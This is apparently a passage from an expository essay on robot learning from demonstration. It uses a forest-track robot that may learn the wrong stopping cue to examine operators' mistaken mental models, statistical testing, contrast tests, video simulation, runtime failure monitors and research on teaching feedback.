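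Suppose the robot heads for a closed barrier without a post, and the operator takes over and brakes. This correction shows that the robot should stop when there is only a bar, but two rules still fit, "stop at a bar" and "stop at either". In the equation with two weights, the same correction would have left only one rule, but a deep network isn't limited to adding up cues. The robot no longer makes the mistake she saw, though it may still halt at every red post, which is a nuisance but not a danger.

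The result is worse if the robot first meets a red post beside an open barrier. It stops, the operator drives it on, and the remaining rules are "stop at a bar" and "stop only where there is both a bar and a post". A robot that has learned the second rule will drive into a closed barrier that has no post, even though it has made no mistakes since her correction. This conclusion is reasoned, not measured, because none of the studies of shortcuts above tested takeovers on a vehicle. It suggests that an operator who has just corrected a robot for stopping needlessly should next test it at a closed barrier without a post, at low speed and with her hand on the controls.

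## What operators believe they have taught

The forest-track operator can't look up the rule the robot learned from her 40 drives. After watching it stop in the clearing a few times, she will still expect it to do something particular at the next barrier, and she will use that expectation to decide where to send it. If she is wrong about how the robot learns or what rule it learned, she has a mental model mismatch.

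### The learning, the rule and the success rate

She has several beliefs about the robot, and any of them can be wrong while the others are right.

| Her belief about | What she may think | What may be true |
|---|---|---|
| How the system learns | The robot picks up each lesson as she gives it | Training starts only after the last drive |
| Which rule it learned | It stops at closed barriers | It stops at red posts |
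| How often it will succeed | It will stop at nearly every barrier | It will stop at nearly every barrier that has a red post |

A person can understand how a system learns without knowing what it has learned. For example, an engineer who can write down the loss for behavioural cloning from memory can't say from that alone whether this network brakes for the bar or for the post.

The operator can also be right about the success rate and wrong about the rule. Ten stops in ten tests justify more confidence that the robot will stop at the clearing, since a robot that stopped only 74% of the time would have about a one-in-twenty chance of stopping all ten times. But these tests don't distinguish between the rules, so if she thought beforehand that the barrier rule was 90% likely, she should still think it 90% likely. She could easily let her justified confidence in the success rate make her too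 confident about the rule.

An operator who uses a robot only where she trained it needs to know only how often it succeeds there. If she uses it somewhere else, that success rate is little help unless she also understands the rule the robot learned. A wrong belief about how the robot learns causes problems earlier, during training, because it affects which demonstrations she gives or leaves out.

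### An argument for expecting error

There is a fairly simple argument that operators will often be wrong about the rule:

1. The operator sees only the robot's behaviour.
2. Wherever she has watched it, the behaviour fits the rule she intended.
3. She fills in the rest as she would for a human pupil.
4. The network's behaviour in the remaining situations differs from a human pupil's.
5. So she will be wrong about what the robot does in some of the places where she hasn't watched it.

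Her reasoning would be sound for a human trainee. Someone who had ridden along on 40 drives would know what barriers are for and wouldn't stop at a red post on an open track. The evidence about shortcuts, such as the robot arm that did whichever task matched its camera position, supports the claim about the network, but the claims about the operator need evidence about people.

### Robots that only seem to learn

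In *Bridging Teacher Expectations and Robot Learning via Coupling Dynamics*, Dallas, Dallas and Louie (2026) reviewed 20 papers on people teaching robots, chosen from the reference list of *Human-Interactive Robot Learning*. For each paper, they compared when the robot's model changed with when the teacher could see signs of a change. The model might never change, or it might change once after the session, after each episode, or at every step. Since teachers can generally see only the robot's behaviour and not its model, Dallas and colleagues date the teacher's belief that the robot has learned something from the first visible sign of learning.

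A robot can show signs of learning when it has learned nothing. In three of the studies, scripted movements, gaze and quick responses made the robots look as if they were learning from the session, although they were not. The teachers changed their demonstrations, exaggerated their actions and adjusted their timing to suit the robots.

Exaggerating actions for the robot's benefit only wastes effort if the robot never learns, but it could do harm in behavioural cloning, because the exaggerated actions go into the training data. If an operator thinks the robot is following along and brakes abruptly for emphasis, the network will learn to brake abruptly.

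A false impression that the robot is learning can also improve the data. In an experiment by Hou and colleagues, which the review covers, the robot learned only after all the demonstrations. For some participants, it moved to a new position between demonstrations, which made it seem to be learning as they taught it. Those participants cared more about giving varied demonstrations, and the robot performed better. But moving the robot would have varied the starting positions whatever people believed, so the belief may not explain all of the improvement.

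Dallas and colleagues call their review preliminary. They also inferred teachers' perceptions from how each study presented the robot's progress, which is less direct than asking the teachers.

Operators know what they recorded, which gives them one source of information besides the robot's behaviour. The forest-track operator was there for all 40 drives and could work out that the red post was in every one. But she would first have to consider that the post might affect the robot, even though it wouldn't affect a human pupil.

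### Tests that people choose for themselves

Whether the behaviour fits the intended rule wherever she has watched it depends on where she watches. Sena and Howard (2019), in *Quantifying Teaching Behaviour in Robot Learning from Demonstration*, provide a way to describe the problem. Let $B$ be the set of situations in which the teacher wants the robot to do the task, and $R$ the set in which it can. Teaching efficacy is the share of the wanted situations that the robot can handle, and teaching efficiency is that share divided by the number of demonstrations $m$:

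$$\varepsilon = \frac{|R \cap B|}{|B|}, \qquad \eta = \frac{\varepsilon}{m}$$

The teacher has to estimate $R$ from the attempts she has watched and what she expected beforehand. If her estimate is too high, she stops teaching too early and leaves gaps, and if it is too low, she keeps giving demonstrations that add nothing. Say the forest-track operator cares about 20 kinds of situation and the robot can handle 12, so the efficacy is 0.6. If she believes the robot can handle all 20, she will stop teaching before it has learned the other 8.

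Sena and Howard tested this with 36 workers at a plant nursery, who had no background in robotics but knew the task well. The workers guided a robot arm by hand to teach it to pick unhealthy plants out of a tray with 100 positions and drop them in a bin. Each worker had three sessions of up to 15 minutes. They were split into four groups of nine, which differed in what they saw the robot do while teaching it.

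| What the workers saw while teaching | Average efficiency | Demonstrations that added little or nothing | Positions the robot still couldn't handle |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attempts | 12.8% | 54 | 499 |
| The robot repeating the plant they had just demonstrated | 13.9% | 51 | 619 |
| Attempts at plants they chose themselves | 15.3% | 39 | 485 |
| Attempts at the four corners and the centre of the tray | 23.5% | 6 | 827 |

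Watching the robot repeat the last lesson helped workers hardly more than watching nothing, though it did help them notice when they had demonstrated the wrong plant. The forest-track operator is doing the same thing when she watches the robot stop in the clearing again. Choosing their own tests helped the workers little more. They knew a lot about plants, but that didn't help them predict where a learner's gaps were likely to be. They also didn't generally improve from one session to the next, so practice alone didn't fix the problem.

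The efficiency score makes the last group look better than it was. A robot that handles 60 positions after two demonstrations scores 30%, while one that handles all 100 after five scores only 20%. The group that saw the corners and the centre gave very few useless demonstrations but left the most gaps. After every demonstration, the workers had to watch five attempts, which took about two minutes, so they may have run out of time. Or they may have thought the robot had seen enough, which would mean they overestimated it despite watching a good sample. Sena and Howard can't tell which. For a vehicle that must stop at barriers, gaps in what it has learned matter far more than the number of demonstrations.

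An earlier experiment suggests more clearly that operators overestimate what they have taught. Thirty people without a technical background taught a small robot arm to move through a maze from any point in a starting zone. Without information about what the arm had learned, they gave too few demonstrations, and only seven taught it reasonably well. When they saw a map of the starting points from which the arm would succeed, all 30 came close to covering the whole zone. Median efficiency rose from 7.6% to 13.4%. Sena and Howard call this an improvement of about 180%, but the new value is about 1.8 times the old one, an increase of about 76%.

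Research on how people learn concepts suggests why repetition helps so little. In *Revisiting Human-Robot Teaching and Learning Through the Lens of Human Concept Learning*, Booth, Sharma and colleagues point out that people form a model of a robot just from watching it, whether consciously or not. MIT's aerospace department, AeroAstro, reports that the researchers examined 35 papers on human-robot teaching using two theories. One of these, the variation theory of learning, describes how people learn a new concept through repetition, contrast, generalisation and variation. According to MIT News, researchers often show people many examples of a robot doing the same task, which provides repetition but not contrast. Ten stops in the clearing on the forest track are repetition of this kind, whereas a red post beside an open track would add contrast and could change the operator's mind about the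 rule.

### Reading the robot as a pupil

According to analogical transfer, the other theory that Booth and colleagues used, people understand something new by comparing it to something familiar. For a machine that learns from being shown, the familiar thing is probably a child, a trainee or a dog. *Can you see how I learn?* (2025), a study of people watching robots learn by trial and error, concludes that observers make sense of these machines with the same framework they use for human minds. The people who trained cartoon dogs were doing something similar when they gave praise as a message, although the program treated it as a reward.

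*Teaching is a Process* (Hilpert, Baraka and Broekens, 2026) looked at how people would teach robots if no interface limited them. Thirty-four people watched videos of two simulated robots at early, middle and late stages of training. One robot had to clean a room without hitting the vases, and the other had to push a box of medicine across a table. After each of the six videos, the participants wrote down how they would help the robot learn, giving 204 answers in total.

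Many answers were the familiar demonstrations, corrections and ratings, but people also wanted to tell the robot facts, such as where the vases were or what its goal was. Hilpert and colleagues infer that these people assumed the robot had an inner picture of the world to which it could add such facts. Others wanted it to avoid places it had already visited, which requires a memory. A simple cloned policy has no memory and no way to take in facts. If the forest-track operator says aloud "it's the barrier that counts, not the post", her words don't change the recording of her drive.

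Some participants would have deliberately done nothing, to let the robot practise or to see whether it could manage alone. A program that treats silence as approval will be wrong when the teacher is only waiting to see whether the robot will brake.

One participant would "make sure to not move anything around after it started to learn". Keeping things in place is considerate to a human beginner, but on the forest track it would leave the red post next to the barrier in every drive. Another participant suggested more varied training scenarios, which is much better advice for a network.

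The answers also suggest that seeing a failure may not be enough to change an operator's mind. Hilpert and colleagues found that people judge whether a robot's behaviour is part of a pattern or a one-off, and whether it has improved. If the forest-track robot halts at a red litter bin, the operator could take this as a sign of the post rule or as a glitch in a robot that is otherwise improving.

Not everyone treated the robots as pupils. Some people suggested engineering changes, such as adding a sensor, fitting a different gripper or rewriting the learning algorithm. Others wanted to redesign the task, for example by removing some of the vases. The analogy with a human pupil is common, but people can drop it, particularly when they think coaching has reached its limit. Hilpert and colleagues describe the study as exploratory. It records what people said they would do for a robot they couldn't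 touch, and one researcher sorted most of the answers into categories, with colleagues reviewing the result.

### Telling teachers about the mismatch

A program might measure the difference between what an operator meant to teach and what the robot learned, and report it while she is teaching. Richter, Wersing and Vollmer (2025), in *Improving Human-Robot Teaching by Quantifying and Reducing Mental Model Mismatch*, tried this with 150 people and a virtual robot learning a puzzle similar to sudoku. The robot had to fill a grid of nine squares with tokens so that no colour, shape or size appeared twice in any row or column.

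In each of up to 25 rounds, the teacher showed the robot three tokens and typed, in at most ten words, what they were meant to teach. The robot never received the words. It learned by a fixed rule that nobody explained to the teachers: three tokens of different colours taught it "unique colours", and three blue ones taught it "blue". A language model matched the typed words to a list of concepts, and a program then calculated the mismatch score

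$$S = 1 - \frac{|I \cap L|}{|L|}$$

where $I$ is the set of concepts the teacher intended in that round and $L$ the set the robot learned. A score of 0 is a perfect match and 1 a complete mismatch. If the robot learned nothing, the score is also 1.

Suppose a teacher wants to show "different shapes and colors" and picks a large blue circle, a medium red circle and a medium yellow square. There are three colours but only two shapes, so the robot learns only "unique colours". The formula divides by the number of concepts the robot learned, so it gives $1 - 1/1 = 0$, a perfect match, even though the robot missed half the lesson. Richter and colleagues give a score of 0.5, which is the result of dividing by the two concepts the teacher intended.

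The choice of denominator would matter for a vehicle. If the forest-track operator means to teach "follow the track" and "stop at closed barriers" but the robot learns only the first, it gets a perfect score under the formula as printed, even though it will drive into a closed barrier. Dividing by the intended concepts catches this failure but misses anything extra the robot learned, such as stopping at red posts. A useful score would have to count both missing and extra concepts.

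Richter and colleagues put 50 people in each of three groups. The first group got feedback based on the mismatch score, the second heard only whether the robot had learned something in the previous round, and the third got no feedback. Every fifth round, all the teachers also saw the robot fill in the grid as well as it could. At the end, the robots had learned an average of 81% of the concepts in the first group, 73% in the second and 68% in the third.

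The difference between 81% and 68% is clearly statistically significant ($t = 2.78$), but the difference between 81% and 73% is borderline ($t = 1.66$). The latter barely passes the usual 5% threshold, and only because Richter and colleagues used a one-sided test, which checks for a difference only in the predicted direction. A two-sided test would give a p-value of about 0.10. The study is therefore good evidence that the mismatch feedback works better than no feedback, but weak evidence that it works better than a plain message that the robot has learned something.

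The mismatch feedback also didn't make people feel they understood the robot better. On a scale from 1 to 5, they rated the statement "I have a correct mental model about how the RiddleBot learns" at 2.06 with mismatch feedback, 2.24 with the plain message and 2.28 with none. Richter and colleagues write in their abstract that the feedback improves understanding, but they base this on the better teaching results and concede that they found no gain in explicit understanding. They suggest that the feedback helped because teachers no longer got good news when the robot had learned something they hadn't meant to teach.

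These ratings count somewhat against the idea that people confidently fill in what they can't see. On average, the teachers were very frustrated and disagreed that they had a correct model. But they also leaned towards agreeing that the robot had "visual limitations", although its fixed learning rule included none. Poor eyesight would be a sensible explanation for a human pupil who kept failing to learn. However, the questionnaire mentioned visual limitations, so it's unclear how many teachers would have thought of them on their own.

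The score could not be applied directly to the forest-track robot. Richter and colleagues knew exactly what their robot had learned because its knowledge was a list of concepts, each either on or off. A deep network has no such list, so someone would first have to find out whether it had learned the barrier rule or the post rule. Once they had, the operator would no longer need the score.

### Predicting whether the robot will succeed

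An operator who doesn't know the rule might still estimate accurately how often the robot will succeed. Sheidlower, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *How Users Understand Robot Foundation Model Performance through Task Success Rates*, with people who hadn't taught the robots. They recruited 112 people online and analysed the answers of 101. Each person judged 16 household tasks, such as lifting an orange out of a bowl, that robot arms had attempted in published evaluations of three learned policies.

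Before each task, the participants saw a picture of the scene and up to four pieces of information:

- the robot's estimate of its own success rate on the task;
- its estimate of how it might fail;
- its actual success rate on a similar task;
- an actual failure on a similar task.

Participants said how confident they were, then watched a video of the robot succeeding or failing, chosen at random in proportion to the real success rate. The "estimates" were measured results on the task itself, so they were better than the estimates a real robot could produce for a task it had never tried, although most came from only five or ten attempts.

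Only the robot's estimate of its own success rate significantly improved people's predictions, which were then right 61.9% of the time. The success rates of the 16 tasks average about 66%, so people would have done better, at about 66%, if they had ignored all the information and always predicted success. If they had predicted success whenever the estimate was above one half, and failure otherwise, they would have been right about 76% of the time.

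Part of the shortfall may come from how Sheidlower and colleagues counted predictions. They treated agreement with "I am confident the robot will be able to successfully perform this task" as a prediction of success and every other answer, including "neutral", as a prediction of failure, rather than asking for a yes-or-no prediction. If one answer in eight was neutral, and the neutral answers were spread evenly over the tasks, counting them as predictions of success would raise 61.9% to 66%. A person can also reasonably think a robot will probably succeed without being confident that it will. One participant said that anything below 70% felt "iffy". The result therefore doesn't show that people do worse than a constant guess, but it gives no sign that they do better.

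People felt more comfortable with a robot in their home when they saw a higher estimate of its success rate. When they reported the highest confidence, the estimate they had seen averaged about 76%. That may be a sign of overconfidence, because a robot with that success rate fails about one time in four. But the scale ended at "strongly agree", so people had no way to indicate whether they meant 76% or 99%.

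The information about similar tasks is the most relevant to an operator who wants to take a robot somewhere new. In the final questionnaire, 84% of participants called the success rate on a similar task useful, a higher share than for any other item, but it didn't significantly improve their predictions. One reason may be that it was misleading for the two hardest tasks. Three researchers judged putting a can of soup in the fridge to be the task most similar to putting a bottle of tea in the fridge door, but the same policy succeeded in four of five attempts with the soup and only one of five with the tea. Pushing down a toaster lever, which also worked once in five attempts, was paired with closing an oven door, which worked four times in five.

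The forest-track operator would be relying on the same kind of evidence if she used the robot's record in the clearing to predict its behavior on the next track. The two barriers may look alike to her, but the record is a reliable guide only if they share the cue that the network uses.

### When operators trust the robot too little

The argument for mismatch predicts that operators will misjudge what the robot has learned, but they may underestimate it as well as overestimate it. Sena and Howard count useless demonstrations as a sign that the teacher underestimates what earlier ones achieved. The nursery workers who saw none of the robot's attempts gave 54 useless demonstrations, though some may not have known what else to show. On the forest track, an operator who doubts that the robot has learned may spend an hour on another 20 drives in the clearing that teach it nothing new.

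People can also distrust good information. In the study by Sheidlower and colleagues, 11 of the written answers expressed doubt about the robot's estimates, while 18 expressed trust in them. The doubters could not have known that the estimates were measured results. Their doubt could well have been justified with a real robot, which may estimate its own chances badly.

Making operators more sceptical in general wouldn't help much if they have the wrong rule in mind, even though too much trust can end in a collision and too little usually means an idle robot or wasted driving. Suppose there are ten closed barriers in the valley, five of them with red posts, and the robot has learned to stop only for the posts. A wary operator might expect it to stop half the time at each barrier. She would be right on average but wrong about every barrier. She will either keep the robot away from five barriers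 where it would have stopped, or accept what she thinks is an even chance at five where it will drive on. To do better, she has to find out that the robot is responding to the posts.

### Novices, nursery workers and trained pilots

Richter, Sheidlower and Hilpert and their colleagues recruited all their participants online except 14 passers-by, whom Sheidlower and colleagues questioned in a university lobby. None of these participants taught a physical robot. Sena and Howard's participants did, but the robots were arms fixed in one place. None of the studies set out to recruit drone pilots, soldiers or other trained vehicle operators, and none asked people which of several rules a robot had learned. The studies support the separate steps of the argument for mismatch better than its conclusion.

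Operators' training could either improve or distort their sense of what they have taught. A drone pilot has seen machines fail in odd ways, so she may be slower to assume that the robot understands. But she is also used to equipment with specified behaviour, and may expect a taught policy to be just as consistent. Knowing the job doesn't by itself tell people how to test a learner, as the nursery workers show. Skill at the controls may not be enough either, since the orchard drone's pilot found its collisions harder to foresee as the policy improved.

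## Checking what was learned and informing the operator

Suppose the forest-track robot drives the track by itself 40 times and stops at the closed barrier every time. If it fails with probability $p$ on each run, the chance of 40 clean runs is $(1-p)^{40}$, which falls to 5% at

$$p = 1 - 0.05^{1/40} \approx 0.072$$

The 95% upper bound on the failure rate is about one in 14 runs. A robot that drove into the barrier that often would still pass the operator's test one time in 20.

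To lower the bound to 1%, she needs 299 clean runs in a row, which take 15 hours at three minutes each. To lower it to 0.1%, she needs 2,995, which take 150 hours. A single failure among the 40 runs raises the bound to about 11%. If she then corrects the robot and retrains the network, she has a new policy and must start counting from zero.

The calculation also assumes that the runs are independent and that the situations in use come from the same range as those tested. Forty runs on one dry afternoon may provide little more information than a single run. If half the barriers in the valley have no red post, the 40 runs provide no information about that half. The robot could fail at every one of them, so the bound for the whole valley is about 54%.

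### Contrast tests for the barrier, the post and the clearing

A contrast test separates cues that always occurred together in training. The 40 drives show the robot what to do when all three cues (closed barrier, red post, clearing) are present and when none is, but not what to do in the other six combinations.

| Test | Barrier rule | Post rule | Clearing rule | Stops only where all three are present |
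|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clearing, barrier closed, post removed | Stops | Drives on | Stops | Drives on |
| Clearing, barrier open, post in place | Drives on | Stops | Stops | Drives on |
| Clearing, barrier open, post removed | Drives on | Drives on | Stops | Drives on |
| Elsewhere, red post beside an open track | Drives on | Stops | Drives on | Drives on |
| Elsewhere, barrier closed, no post | Stops | Drives on | Drives on | Drives on |
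| Elsewhere, barrier closed, red post | Stops | Stops | Drives on | Drives on |

Each of the six scenes has two possible answers, so 64 rules fit the training drives. The table shows only four of them. The last one shown is the most dangerous, because a robot that follows it will drive into every closed barrier except the one in the clearing.

In three of the tests the robot has nothing to hit, so an operator will probably run those first. But in all three, a robot with the last rule behaves the same as one that has learned the barrier rule. Harmless tests can therefore reveal some wrong rules, but they can't confirm that the robot has learned the right one. To confirm that, the operator has to find out what the robot does at a closed barrier when familiar cues are missing.

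She needs only a few runs to tell these rules apart. Suppose a robot does what its rule predicts 95% of the time. Each time it stops at a closed barrier in a different place with no post, that stop is 19 times as likely under the barrier rule as under any of the other three, and three stops in a row are 6,859 times as likely. However, three clean runs only bound the failure rate at the new barrier below 63%. She therefore needs contrast tests to find the rule and repeated runs to measure how reliably the robot follows it.

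She can also run the dangerous tests without letting the robot drive. She steers towards the barrier herself while a laptop feeds the camera images to the network and records the commands it would have given. If the network takes speed as an input, she should look only at the images from before she brakes, because a network with the slowing rule will command braking as soon as she does. This check misses failures caused by the robot's own drifting, but it would reveal the post rule without a collision.

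Contrast tests cover only the cues that somebody suspected. Pomerleau discovered that his van relied on the ditch by driving the road in the other direction, which changed the position of everything at once. Driving the forest track in the opposite direction, at another hour, or with the camera slightly turned may reveal a cue that the operator hadn't thought of.

### Rehearsing a test in generated video

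A computer can generate the altered scenes and run the policy in them. *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator* describes how Google DeepMind did this for a two-armed robot on a table:

1. An image editor changes a real camera picture according to a written description, such as "add a blue teacup".
2. A version of Google's video generator Veo 2 produces matching pictures for the robot's three other cameras.
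3. The policy receives the pictures and an instruction, and returns movements.
4. Another version of the generator, trained further on recordings of robots, takes the current pictures and the planned movements and generates the pictures that should follow. These go back to the policy.
5. After eight seconds of video, a person judges whether the robot succeeded.

The team used a simulator to compare eight versions of a policy on five tasks, with 80 combinations of scene and instruction, and checked the predictions in more than 1,600 trials on real robots. The simulator ranked the versions well, but it predicted lower success rates than the robots achieved.

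To score a ranking, the team used the mean maximum rank violation

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\max_j \;|R_i-R_j|\cdot \mathbb{1}[\text{the simulator puts } i \text{ and } j \text{ in the wrong order}]$$

where $R_i$ is the real success rate of version $i$. Swapping two versions that really succeed 70% and 60% of the time costs each of them 0.10, while swapping two that are equally good costs nothing. When the team ranked kinds of change (new background, new object and so on) by how much they harmed one policy, the score was 0.06, so any conditions in the wrong order had fairly similar real success rates.

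The team also used the simulator to find dangerous behaviour. In one generated scene, the instruction was "Quick, grab the red block!", and the gripper touched a person's hand on its way to the block. In another, the robot closed a laptop that had scissors lying on it. The team rebuilt these scenes with real props and saw the same behaviour. These few confirmed cases show that the method can find real faults, but they don't show how many it misses.

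Eight seconds would just cover the forest-track robot's approach to a barrier, with two seconds of driving and six of braking. The main obstacle is the data needed to train the video generator. DeepMind trained it further on a large collection of recordings from many robot tasks, and an operator with 40 drives has nothing comparable. The generator also simulated contact poorly, and objects sometimes appeared out of nowhere when the gripper touched something. This should matter less for a vehicle that is supposed to stop short of an obstacle.

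She could get much of the benefit from the first step alone. She can have an image editor erase the red post from 20 recorded pictures of the barrier, then check whether the network still returns a braking command. Editing may leave traces that affect the network, so she should confirm the result at a real barrier, as DeepMind's team did with real objects.

### Detecting a failure while it happens

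Tests before use can't cover every scene, so engineers also build monitors that run alongside the policy. Agia presents one called Sentinel, which checks for erratic behaviour and for lack of progress.

The first check works on policies that predict chunks of actions and can return different chunks for the same image, such as diffusion policies. If the forest-track robot predicts 20 actions and carries out 10 before predicting again, the last 10 actions of the old chunk and the first 10 of the new one cover the same second of driving. The monitor draws many chunks from the policy at each of the two prediction times and measures how far apart the two sets are over that second.

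A consistency check has to compare sets of sampled action chunks because single chunks can differ even when the policy is sound. For example, a sound policy approaching a tree may return "left" half the time and "right" half the time, so two single draws from the same policy will often disagree. If nearly all draws are "left" at one moment and "right" at the next, the policy is switching direction and may hit the tree.

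The monitor adds up these distances over the run:

$$\eta_t = \sum_{i} \hat D(\text{old prediction}_i,\ \text{new prediction}_i)$$

The monitor raises an alarm when $\eta_t$ passes a threshold. To set the threshold, the engineer records the totals from successful runs and picks a value that, say, 95% of them stay below. Agia proves that, with enough recordings, at most about 5% of successful runs of the same kind will then trigger a false alarm. Ten recordings are too few, because a new successful run has a 1-in-11 chance of exceeding all of them. Even a threshold at the highest total would therefore give a false-alarm rate of about 9%. The method doesn't guarantee what share of failures the monitor will catch, because the threshold is based only on successful runs.

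The second check uses a vision-language model to assess whether the robot is still making progress, given video of the run, a description of the task and the time limit. It is meant to catch robots that stall or do the wrong thing without moving erratically.

Agia tested both on a real wheeled robot with an arm. The robot had to push a chair under a table, and the test covered 10 successful and 10 failed runs.

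| Monitor | Failed runs caught | Successful runs without an alarm | Average time to alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consistency check | 8 of 10 | 9 of 10 | 9.8 s |
| Video check (GPT-4o) | 9 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 12.9 s |
| Both | 10 of 10 | 9 of 10 | 9.6 s |

Catching 10 failures out of 10 is encouraging, but by the same formula as for the barrier, the monitor could still miss up to 26% of such failures. In simulation, which had more runs, the consistency check alone caught 44% of the failures in which the robots moved steadily but made no progress. The combination caught 93%, with a false alarm rate 7 percentage points higher.

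An alternative is to raise an alarm whenever the camera images look unlike those from successful runs. In a simulated task where two robots close a box, Agia changed the box's size, and the policy then succeeded in only 41% of runs. The alarm based on unfamiliar images went off in every run, successful or not. The best version of the consistency check caught 99% of the failures and let 93% of the successes pass. A monitor that responds only to unfamiliar images would therefore stop the robot in many situations it could handle.

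The comparison might turn out differently for the forest track. A robot with the post rule that meets a closed barrier without a post will drive steadily towards it, and its successive predictions will agree, so the consistency check would probably not flag a failure. That leaves the video check, but GPT-4o took an average of 14 seconds to answer in Agia's tests, and a robot moving at one metre per second covers the last three metres in three seconds. Agia argues that steady failures seldom need urgent intervention, which is reasonable for a robot that stalls beside a chair but not for a vehicle heading for a barrier. Even a faster model would have to predict the collision, and Sentinel only detects failures as they occur.

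For this robot, the cruder alarm may be better. It would stop the robot at many harmless new places, and the operator would have to look and decide each time. That may be acceptable on a forest track with two barriers a day, but not for a drone that passes a new tree every few seconds. The alarms would also show her where to record more drives. Methods that trace and remove misleading demonstrations could then use failed runs at those places as input.

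### Has the operator demonstrated enough?

*Autonomous Assessment of Demonstration Sufficiency via Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) proposes a way for a robot that infers a reward function to estimate, during teaching, whether it needs more demonstrations. The robot keeps many candidate reward functions, each with a probability given the demonstrations so far. For each candidate, it calculates the regret, meaning how much worse its current policy would do than the best possible policy if that candidate were what the operator wanted. It then looks at the high end of the range of regrets, using a measure that finance calls value-at-risk.

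Suppose the program draws 100 candidates and the operator wants 95% confidence that the robot loses no more than 5% of the achievable score. If the policy loses 2% under 96 candidates and 60% under the other 4, the 95th-smallest loss is 2%, and teaching can stop. If it loses 60% under 6 candidates instead of 4, the 95th-smallest loss is 60%, and the robot should ask for more teaching. A second version of the test measures how much the policy improves on a baseline instead of how close it comes to the best achievable score.

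In simulation, the method gave accurate assessments, and robots needed fewer demonstrations when they requested them from particular states. In a user study, robots reached the performance levels people had asked for without needing perfect demonstrations or too many of them.

Whether the method would help with the red post depends on two choices an engineer makes beforehand. First, the engineer must include both the barrier and the post among the things the reward can refer to. If the only candidates concern posts, the program will become confident about the wrong goal. Second, the engineer must have the program calculate regret over the places where the robot will work. On the old track, a policy that stops for posts has no regret even if the operator cares only about barriers, so the program would report that 40 drives are enough. If the calculation also includes barriers without posts,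 the same policy has large regret under the barrier candidate, and the robot would ask for a drive at such a barrier.

The US Army wanted something similar for the river-crossing robot in its project with the University of Texas at Austin. The robot was to update a numerical estimate of its own ability as the soldier taught it, and to meet set standards of assurance. According to the Federal Laboratory Consortium's *Army gives ground robots driver education for difficult tasks* (2020), the researchers planned a year of simulation and then, by mid-2022, tests on a Clearpath Warthog. The soldier would use the robot's degree of confidence to decide whether to send it across. That estimate would have to account for any difference in current or bed between the river used in rehearsal and the next one.

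### Choosing which behaviour to show

An engineer with a good test report still has to make sure the operator understands it. Showing her everything the robot does would take too long, and most of it would be uneventful driving. A summary can instead focus on critical states, the situations where the choice of action greatly affects the outcome. On the forest track, the point three metres before the barrier is critical, unlike a straight stretch.

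If a program selects critical moments by the policy's own estimates of what matters, the summary of a robot with the post rule will show many approaches to red posts. It won't show a closed barrier without a post, because the policy doesn't distinguish that from ordinary track. The operator would see a series of well-timed stops and become more confident that the robot had learned the barrier rule. Her summary should include scenes where the plausible rules lead to different behaviour, like those in the table of contrast tests.

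Another approach treats the person as the learner in inverse reinforcement learning. Narayan (2025), in *Teaching Robot Policies to Humans Using Erroneous Examples*, describes the method. The robot's reward is a weighted sum of features, and the person watches the robot and infers the weights. Each demonstration rules out some of them:

$$w^\top(\mu_{\text{shown}} - \mu_{\text{alternative}}) \ge 0$$

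Here $w$ contains the weights, and each $\mu$ gives the total amount of each feature along a route. A viewer who sees the robot choose gravel over grass can narrow down the weights, just as a program can from the operator's choices at a fork. A program can keep a set of weights that the viewer may have in mind and show the demonstration that would rule out the most wrong ones.

In earlier studies that Narayan cites, people predicted robots' actions better when the demonstrations became gradually harder and when they got feedback on test questions, but their accuracy still seemed limited for complicated policies. The method also requires a known reward function. A cloned policy has none, so for the forest-track robot an engineer would have to choose the scenes by hand.

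### Do wrong examples help people predict a robot?

In mathematics classes, pupils often remember a method better if they had to explain and correct somebody else's mistake. Narayan tested whether this also helps people learn robot policies. Thirty-nine people learned about two simulated robots on small grids. One was a taxi that delivers a package, and the other could pick up a skateboard to save energy. Coloured shapes replaced mud and recharging stations so that nobody could guess the rules from everyday knowledge.

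All participants watched the same demonstrations and answered questions about new grids along the way. One group predicted the robot's route. A second group also explained its reasoning. The third group saw a wrong route, chosen because many people in an earlier study had made that mistake, and had to explain the error and give the right route. All three groups then predicted routes on more new grids, immediately and again about a day later.

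This directly tests whether people can predict behaviour in new situations. The groups didn't differ significantly in the number of correct routes, either immediately ($p = 0.53$) or later ($p = 0.87$). The results supported none of Narayan's six hypotheses, including those about how much people felt they had understood and how taxing they found the task.

The abstract nevertheless says the findings suggest better retention. This refers to a trend in which the two groups that gave explanations improved slightly between the tests, while the first group got slightly worse. The difference was far from significant ($p = 0.59$ for correct routes), and only 30 people took the second test, including 8 of the 13 who had explained their own reasoning. Narayan estimates that a proper test would need 20 to 40 people per group. The study was too small to show that wrong examples don't help, but it gives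 an operator no reason to rely on them.

People who talked about costs and rewards in their explanations did better than people who said they were copying what they had seen. Of the 25 people who gave explanations, 15 talked about costs and rewards and only two about copying, so this comparison is weak too. The better learners may also have given better explanations.

In the pilot study, participants often rated a question as more informative when it confirmed what they already believed. Asking an operator whether a demonstration was helpful is therefore a poor check. It would be better to show her a photograph of a new barrier, ask what the robot will do there, and compare her answer with what the robot does.

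### A robot that shows its prediction while somebody teaches it

Operators might notice a wrong rule sooner if the robot displayed its next action during the lesson. Huang, Huang and colleagues tried this with a sorting task in *Nonverbal Robot Feedback for Human Teachers* (2019). Objects lay in two rings around three bins. Inner-ring objects belonged in the nearest bin, and outer-ring ones belonged in the bin with the same shape. Whenever the teacher picked up an object, the robot moved towards the bin it predicted she would choose, quickly if its confidence was high and slowly if it was low. Then the teacher showed it the right bin.

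Eighty-seven people taught a virtual learner online, first without this display and then with it. The researchers varied the learner between people. Each teacher estimated, on a scale from 0 to 1, how well the learner had understood a sorting rule. The researchers calculated the teacher's error by subtracting the learner's actual performance on objects covered by that rule from this estimate.

| Learner | Effect on the teacher's estimate | Effect on the learner's performance |
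|---|---|---|
| Starts with no preference | More accurate for both rules | No significant change |
| Starts with a strong preference for the nearest bin | No significant improvement | Better |
| Can't represent shape | More accurate for the shape rule | Worse |

The last row is the most relevant to a robot that has learned the wrong rule. Without the display, people overestimated how well the learner had learned the shape rule. With it, they kept giving examples of that rule until they realised that the learner would never learn it. The extra examples made its performance worse, but the teachers ended up with a more accurate idea of what it could do. An operator who knows that a robot can't tell barriers from posts is much safer than one whose robot is slightly better but who doesn't know about this limitation.

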